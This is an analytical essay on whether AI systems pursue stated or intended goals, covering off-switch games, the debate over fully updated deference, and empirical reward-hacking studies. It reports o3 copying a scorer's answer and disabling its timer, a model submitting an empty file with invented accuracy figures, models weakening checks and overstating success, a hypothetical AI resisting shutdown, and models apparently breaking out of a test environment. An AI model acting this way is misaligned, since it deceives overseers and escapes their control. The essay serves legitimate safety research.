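Now suppose that the designers leave the meaning of "happy" open. The AI has 60% credence, or confidence, that it means pleasure, and 40% that it means a life people direct for themselves. If it means pleasure, the drip is worth 10, and if it means a self-directed life, the drip is worth −100. Asking first is worth 5 either way. The expected value of the drip is

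0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34,

so the AI asks. It would continue to ask until its credence in the self-directed life fell below about 4.5%. Protests can now change its decision, because they are evidence about what its goal is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this idea as a game, the kind now called an assistance game. A person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The robot learns about it from what the person does. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to provide coffee, without wanting any for itself.

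In such a game, people sometimes do better by teaching than by acting as they would alone. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Alone, she would make two paperclips, and a robot that took this as a plain sign of her taste would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that understands she is teaching it can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

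The value of 5 for asking was an assumption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates what asking is worth. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, announce it and wait, or switch itself off for a score of 0. If it waits, the person can allow the plan or switch the robot off. If she never errs, she allows the plan only when it is good for her. Waiting then gives the AI in the drip example a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0, an expected value of 6. The table also shows what happens if she makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

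| Credence that "happy" means pleasure | Use the drip at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −34 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.05 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.81 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could do either good or harm. But the advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. When the person is fallible, the AI in the table stops asking at 99%, because it expects to lose more from her mistakes than it gains from her knowledge.

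Designers sometimes want an AI to understand what a person meant and still not pursue it. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers have to find. A robot that is too sure of what people want has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too unsure defers too often to be much use.

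### What counts as evidence of intent

An assistance game gives an AI a rule for learning its goal instead of a fixed goal, and someone has to write that rule. Yudkowsky objects that a mistake in the rule can be as dangerous as a mistake in a fixed goal. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. According to the argument for assistance games, the AI should let itself be switched off, because people know better than it does which of the three they want. But it can instead resist, find out which they want, and then fill the universe with that, which by its own standards is better than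 being off. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult people only until it has learned all it can from them. It can foresee this, so it may resist being switched off even while it is still unsure.

The AI never considers that people might want neither paperclips nor staples. An AI that gives a possibility zero probability cannot learn by ordinary updating that it is true, whatever evidence it receives. Similarly, an AI that was unsure only whether "happy" meant intense pleasure or lasting pleasure would treat people's protests as evidence for one or the other.

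Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied that this failure requires a very bad starting point, in which the AI gives zero probability to every goal except a few absurd ones. He also rejected the complaint that a learning rule merely moves the problem up a level. Someone who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write a method for finding it and prove the method correct. And if the AI ended up with a goal 0.1% away from the true one, people would probably still do far better than they could on their own.

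Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. But he expects any rule people currently know how to state would lead the AI to settle on something far from human values, even after it has gathered all the evidence it thinks worth having. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that nobody can correct.

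Even if the AI starts with a broad range of possible meanings, the outcome also depends on its rule for interpreting what it observes. Suppose that the AI with 40% credence in the self-directed life sees two patients on a pleasure-giving drug beg to stay on it. Its rule treats each plea as nine times more likely if "happy" means pleasure than if it means a self-directed life. If the AI counts the pleas as independent evidence, its credence in the self-directed life falls to 0.8%, and the drip now scores higher than asking, which scores 5. Another rule might treat begging as a symptom of addiction that is equally likely on either meaning, which would leave the credence at 40%. Both AIs would calculate correctly from the same observations, but reach different results because their designers made different decisions about what begging is evidence of.

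Assistance games still improve on a fixed formula, since people can correct many ordinary mistakes while the AI remains uncertain. They also show that engineers can describe "doing what people meant" as a mathematical goal, at least in small games. Getting a trained network to adopt that goal is a separate problem. Yudkowsky's side objected that nobody knew how to do it, and Russell answered that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He thought future AI might combine such networks with parts that people can program.

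### Does settling a vague goal lead to ethics?

Petersen is more hopeful about an AI that has to work out its own goal. Designers cannot fully define even a paperclip, so the AI must learn the rest of its goal. This creates a puzzle, because to learn a better final goal the AI needs a standard for what makes one better, and that standard then seems to have been its real final goal all along. Without a standard, any change would be arbitrary.

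Petersen's answer is coherence, or how well an agent's beliefs and goals fit together. He thinks coherence can guide an AI's reasoning without being a goal itself, and that seeking it leads towards ethics. Because software can copy itself, an AI has no sharp line between its own future self and another agent that carries on its goals. If it expects its successors to continue its project, it should see that it is continuing the project of its predecessors, including its designers. It can then work out why they wanted paperclips and aim to make useful ones. A designer might have a bad motive, such as a grudge against an office supply store, but her goals are connected with other people's too. The AI therefore ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

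The step from successors to predecessors is the weakest. An AI may learn a lot about itself by studying why people built it, but that doesn't mean it must want what they wanted. People know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, and many use contraception without being incoherent.

Petersen also makes an exception for goals so simple that the AI has nothing left to learn about them. A precise formula for brain chemistry might be such a goal, so his argument is least reassuring about the machine that uses the drip. It is stronger for an AI that is given only the words "make people happy" and must work out what they mean. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

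### Reflection and the two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but think people misuse it. The standard argument that AI is dangerous combines the thesis with the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. They say the claim about control concerns general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but exceeds it in almost every field. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise, the conclusion does not follow.

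General intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on goals. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that becomes dangerous because it realises that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a machine that can reason about the world outside the game would never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go.

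Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could consider changing its goal but would need a standard for comparing goals, and the one it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. In his main exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

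Häggström also suggests that the Go machine would reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, because by its measure the claim is false. This is less convincing, because people who make the claim do not mean that the killing would lose games of Go, and a superintelligence would know that. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a better answer. He allows that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at moral questions and write excellent ethics papers, but says it could still have no motive to act on its conclusions.

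People sometimes revise their deepest goals, which needs explaining if intelligence has no influence on those goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This seems doubtful as a full account, since some people have starved themselves for a cause. Dung also suggests that AI systems get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including one it can earn in a video game by moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complicated real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained on.

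Müller and Cannon's argument is therefore stronger for an AI with several loosely ranked goals, as people have, because it might well use some of them to criticise the rest. The fixed pleasure-maximiser has only one goal, so its reflection always comes back to how much pleasure would result.

### Would moral knowledge supply the motive?

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, could deny that assumption. In their view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that forcing people onto a drip is wrong, and this discovery would be enough to make it stop.

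For intelligence alone to make an AI act morally, three things must be true together. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and anyone who learns them must be moved to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers call the last claim moral internalism. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

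Even strong internalism may not help, according to Dung, because it concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but has no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person can exist, but say the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be right or wrong. They could say the same of an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, but saying so would not stop the AI. Bostrom makes the related point that an AI might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend moral facts fully.

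If the Tall Order did hold, the AI would pursue what is right, which might not be what its makers meant. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts this consequence, arguing that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström points to a case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires only maximising pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to do what the Golem Genie does with that theory, which would kill everyone.

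## Do today's language models pursue the stated goal or the intended one?

Most of the stories about drips and jars date from before any machine could hold a sensible conversation. Current language models can explain why a person who asks for happiness does not want a dopamine drip, so researchers can test what they do when the stated goal differs from the intended one. In ordinary conversation, models mostly pursue the intended goal. On hard programming tasks with an automatic score, many sometimes raise the score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, and at least some can recognize that they are doing so.

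### What GPT-4 changed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic, because it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. An older essay by Yudkowsky imagined a genie that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it. On Barnett's view, language models would avoid this kind of literal reading.

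In Barnett's summary, which he admits is a rough caricature, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they never claimed an AI would fail to understand human values, only that it might not care about them. Bensinger had made this point with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares had written that most of the problem lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal.

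Barnett accepts that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thinks they did expect difficulty with a separate problem, value identification, which means getting a function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI that understood human values perfectly might be no help with this, because it could lie or stay silent. With GPT-4, people can read and check the model's judgements. Developers might soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the value function for another machine, though this would not make the other machine care about the function.

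He supports this with statements MIRI's researchers made at the time. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about. MIRI's 2017 research agenda called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine.

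These quotations show that MIRI thought specification was hard. But the same agenda says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them, so the reply is not a later invention. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

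How far GPT-4 solves value identification depends on how people use its answers. Barnett asks only that the function be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and he considers a higher standard unreasonable. That is enough for a model that gives advice, but it may not be if an optimiser searches for whatever the model rates most highly. The model's ratings then become another proxy, and learned reward models have failed when optimised in this way. Nobody has shown that a model that condemns the drip would also rule out every other bad outcome such a search might find. Barnett's argument is strongest against the idea that designers must write a definition of happiness by hand.

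### Strange motives and safe refusals

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their more recent position in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarises their argument that current methods leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward during training. On this account, the world that would best satisfy those drives has almost no value for people, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

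In this argument, the main danger is now that training might not make the AI want the stated goal at all, rather than that the goal is badly worded. Such an AI is more like the one that learned to collect seashells than the one that uses the drip.

Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be so strange. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding particular behaviour. He grants that an AI can have a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that having it early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene.

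Carlsmith also complained that people who worry about AI count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Most of the bad behaviour on record served aims that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

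Carlsmith's main reply is that safety could depend on an AI following instructions and refusing certain kinds of action, such as deceiving people or seizing power, rather than on it wanting the right future. Such an AI could reject the drip without a perfect theory of happiness, as long as it was firmly reluctant to force things on people. He compares it to an image classifier that recognises cats differently from humans but gets enough of the pictures right.

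Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers should aim for an obedient AI before a perfectly benevolent one, but they expect this to fail too. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is only moderately more hopeful. An AI with some long-term goal might look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover, and strange motives are harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power. His proposal requires models to reject options they recognise as unwanted, and researchers can check whether current models do.

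### Asking a model about its own cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave models tasks in software development and AI research, each with an automatic score. Several models engaged in reward hacking, which here means getting a high score without doing what the task was for.

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system calculated the correct answer first, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched the scoring system for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the system measure its running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

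METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its reward hack did fit what the user wanted, which suggests that the question did not simply prompt it to answer "no". But METR asked after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked. They don't show that it had considered the user's intention while planning.

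METR contrasts this with older cases, such as a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling for points. That program had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that anything was wrong. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including a video-game agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. They conclude that these failures persist in large models trained on internet data and can be worse there. Because they chose the accounts for being surprising, the collection does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

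METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what it wanted. It added various sentences to the prompt for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack, out of 20 |
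|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| A request not to cheat | 16 |
| A request not to reward hack | 14 |
| A statement that researchers would use the script against Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that most runs contained a plan to reward hack, regardless of what METR added to the prompt.

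A model that cheats after being asked not to violates both the wording and the intention of the request, whereas the dopamine drip satisfies the engineers' wording. METR's task in effect contained two stated goals, an instruction and a score, and o3 usually pursued the score, so better wording would not have fixed the problem. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It suspects that o3 had learned in training that such methods earn reward, and applied them to tests that resembled its training.

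This result may not show how o3 behaves elsewhere. METR says o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome, and could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was artificial. METR also chose this task from a group where reward hacking was common. Across HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an earlier version of o3 reward hacked in only 0.7% of runs, though METR may have missed some. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one similar case among them, though they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

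### How often do models exploit a task?

The rates vary widely between models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through computer logs. Each task had an honest solution and a shortcut of the kind that ordinary testing set-ups often leave open. The instructions told the model to complete the task and did not mention cheating or oversight.

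Thaman also made harder versions, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the same shortcuts available. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which each used an exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
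| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two Claude models may still cheat occasionally, since their zeros are compatible with true rates of up to about 1.3%. Their increases on the harder tasks are too small to be individually significant, but the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Successful honest solutions typically took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so Thaman suggests that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes long compared with the shortcut.

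Skill does not explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and o3 87.9%, yet only o3 used exploits on them. Training may explain more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a basic design and initial training text, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The comparison still counts against the idea that capability alone makes a model respect people's purposes.

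It is less clear how often the models knew they were exploiting a task. Where Thaman could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit reason, usually presented as ordinary efficiency. In one log-tracing task, o3 found a file of ready-made answers next to the logs and copied them. The instructions did not mention the file, and somebody who wanted the answers quickly might not have minded. In another task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It noticed that the checker never opened the model, so it submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures and explained that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Nobody who wanted a working model would accept that, but a single exploit rate counts both kinds of case together.

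Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate. These measures are useful to anyone running such a system, but they work by removing opportunities to exploit loopholes, so they do not show that a model would ignore a loophole nobody had noticed.

### Newer models

None of the models in the benchmark is more recent than late 2025. Rogero, who writes for MIRI and so for one side of the dispute with Barnett, collects later figures:

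- METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a software test.
- The software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out.
- METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks, and it did not trust the resulting score as a measure of the model's ability.
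- The research organisation Transluce looked at real coding sessions with users. It found many cases of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

These figures don't establish a trend, because each comes from a different test and people tend to publish results from tests on which models cheated. A model could cheat 80% of the time on MirrorCode and almost never on easier work. Rogero also reports conflicting findings on whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, while a third found less reward hacking in more capable models.

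In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. If so, they pursued a score in ways that nobody had asked for and no reasonable user would have approved.

### Recognising a gap and using it

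METR's question to o3 shows that a finished model can recognise an unwanted shortcut. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, investigated how models come to do this. They trained open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to solve programming problems, and based the reward on a set of tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. A second, sound set of tests measured whether the programs worked but did not affect the reward.

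As the main model, which has 14 billion parameters, was trained, its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the sound tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its programs were hacks, which passed the flawed tests but failed the sound ones.

Beigi and colleagues measured the model's understanding separately from this behaviour. At each stage they showed programs to the model and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Other models graded the answers, and their grades agreed with human grades on 92% of a sample. The model became able to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to reason about loopholes at about step 103. It began hacking frequently only at about step 164.

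The model's explanations also changed. Asked about the same faulty programs, it defended them as correct in 82% of cases at step 40 but in only 14% at step 200, when it acknowledged in 74% of cases that they were wrong. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its answer did not solve the problem, but that it would submit the answer because the tests would accept it.

The same exploit therefore had different explanations at different times. Early on, the model seems to have mistaken the trick for a solution, which fits the reasoning-error view. Later it could describe the mistake but still made it. More knowledge did not bring its behaviour closer to the intended goal, because the training rewarded something else.

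The model could also know about a loophole without using it. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training one copy on the sound tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the model's ability to explain the loopholes hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They also trained other copies with two of the three loopholes closed, and those copies switched to the remaining one.

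Beigi and colleagues also suppressed the patterns of network activity associated with this understanding. The hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's ordinary programming ability barely declined. The understanding therefore seems to contribute to the hacking, but suppressing it also produced more plain failures, and the researchers do not offer it as a clean remedy. They planted the loopholes themselves and studied only programming, so companies' models may not develop in the same order.

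### Does knowing exploitation reveal a final goal?

A model that recognises a shortcut as unwanted and takes it anyway has not simply misunderstood the request, but it may not have a stable final goal like the drip machine's. It might value high scores for their own sake. It might only have a habit of exploiting tests that look like its training, as some people cheat only at board games. Or it might have several competing tendencies, so that it tries to help on easy tasks and chases the score on hard ones.

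Most of the evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. Exploit rates rise with task difficulty, which could reflect either a conflict between motives or a model that pursued only high scores and worked honestly whenever that was easier. Further training with a different reward changed the behaviour of Beigi's model, but such training can alter a goal as well as a habit. To show that a model has a final goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same thing across very different situations, including some where doing so brought no reward.

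An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero describes, comes closer. The researchers used extra training to give o3 beliefs about what its user and developer wanted and what the grading program rewarded, and made the human instructions conflict with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its original training progressed. This looks more like a general interest in what graders reward than a collection of separate tricks. But the experiment covered only one family of models in situations with a grader, so it provides little evidence about what those models would do without one.

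Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where a model learns it. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, was better at limiting the spread of bad behaviour, though nobody fully understands why. One possible reason is that a model which exploits a test with permission is not learning to defy its instructions. If so, what a model learns from an exploit depends partly on whether it believes the exploit is forbidden. That would be hard to explain if the model had no grasp of people's intentions.

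### User approval as a proxy for welfare

The closest real case to a literal reading of a welfare goal is an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 for GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT chatbot. Users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed nearly anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days and admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

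OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a useful one, so their ratings measure how pleased they are at the time and only roughly reflect how much the answer helps them. Hibbard's revised plan relied on a similar signal.

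The update also fits the pattern in which a proxy and the intended goal improve together at first and then diverge. Ratings can be a good guide while a model is learning to avoid rude or useless answers. After that, the easiest way to raise ratings further may be to agree with people more.

Pinker argues that competent engineers would test a machine before relying on it, and OpenAI did test this update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. Pinker could fairly answer that OpenAI noticed the mistake and reversed it within days. It could do so because the flattery was obvious and the model could not resist being withdrawn.

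This case differs from the drip because user ratings were only one of the rewards, nobody optimised them to an extreme, and the harm was mostly reversible. It is also unclear whether the model could have recognised its flattery as unwanted, because OpenAI's account does not report asking it a question like the one METR asked o3. The case shows that a reward for pleasing people can make a model worse for them, but not that the model knew what people wanted and preferred their approval.

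Such a reward can easily favor the wrong thing. Rogero reports that OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and that the model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The chatbot learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models. Several versions of ChatGPT developed what looked like an obsession with goblins. The reward explains this unintended result without a theory of an alien goal.

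### Models asked to make themselves happier

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave language models the explicit goal of making themselves happier. Six models could rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In the happiness condition, the instructions asked for a happier version of the model, specified that this meant the model and "not the user", and left the meaning of happiness open.

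The models interpreted the word very differently. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1 gave itself long lists of permissions, such as permission to stop without second-guessing itself, and one of its prompts grew to 2,813 words. Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of characters, each finding fault with the one before. GPT-4o wrote cheerful prose about the joy of existence, and its three final prompts contained 81 statements about things to embrace and none about things to avoid.

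These differences show that "happier" does not have one obvious meaning, even for models trained on much of the same human writing. Claude's prompts emphasised curiosity and honesty, while those of GPT-4o and Grok-4 emphasised contentment and play. No formula required the models to count pleasure, so they could interpret the goal, and most treated it as a question about values.

The study cannot show whether any model became happier, or whether it had any happiness to increase. Stroganov analysed the text of the prompts, not how models behaved with them over time. A model could change only text, so the closest it could come to stimulating its reward directly was to write that it felt wonderful. GPT-4o's prompts may be an example of this, but they may equally be an ordinary attempt at an odd writing exercise.

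The study also gives a reason to distrust the models' descriptions of their own progress. When Stroganov asked them to improve themselves in any way they liked, GPT-4o repeatedly reported improvements. A blind judge then compared answers from before and after 20 of its changes, and had no reliable preference for either version in any of the 20 comparisons.

In eight of the 18 happiness runs, the final prompt did not mention a user. The instructions had told the models to leave the user's happiness out, so the omission does not show that a model forgets about people while pursuing its goal. To learn what a model would do if asked to make people happy, researchers would have to give it that instruction, some control over simulated people's lives, and an option that raises their measured pleasure while making those lives worse.

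## Could any written goal capture what people mean by welfare?

To test an AI on simulated people, researchers would have to decide which simulated lives were going well and write that down. The specification-limit view holds that no fixed written objective could get this completely right. Some defenders of the view think the full description would be too long to write. Others cite proofs that certain goals cannot take the mathematical form that AI systems use, and others argue that human values are not the kind of thing a fixed description can capture. Even if they are all right, an AI with an imperfect goal would not necessarily put people on a dopamine drip.

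### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows how much a simple wish leaves out. In its main example, someone who uses a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. They own an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so the owner selects the mother's body with a scanner and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, so a burning beam crushes the owner before they can press it.

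If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The owner wanted her to live, and also to be healthy, free of trauma and in touch with her family. The owner would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but would rather not, and may not know whether they would give up every copy of a Bach fugue. The wish leaves all of this out, even though it affects which rescue is best.

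A person's brain is finite, so some finite message would describe every judgement that person would make. Yudkowsky thinks the message would be very long, and concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in 2024, he says that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and so about what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand.

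The essay therefore rules out a short wish, but not a sufficiently long one. Nobody would have to type out the long wish, since a trained network can store a great deal of information about human judgement. Whether it stores enough is an empirical question, and Barnett's argument about GPT-4 is one attempt to answer it.

How much a wish must include also depends on how strongly the device favours some futures over others. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a one in 1,000 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the owner asks only for her to be outside, both futures satisfy the wish equally, so the rescue remains ten times as likely as the explosion. If the owner instead rewards distance, so that a future with her 100 metres away is 100 times as likely to escape a reset as one with her 30 metres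 away, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. Neither wish requires her to survive, but the first favours the explosion much less. The first is still risky, because a fall from a window might be more likely than either the rescue or the explosion. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by exempting genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.

### How people manage with incomplete contracts

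People often give one another incomplete instructions, usually without terrible results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing an AI's reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. But people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, courts cannot check some facts, and sometimes both sides prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

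Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and call errors in them "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison with contracts to language models. A complete contract for a chatbot would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of request and answer, and there are far too many pairs to list.

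Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. Courts and custom add implied terms to the contract, so a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

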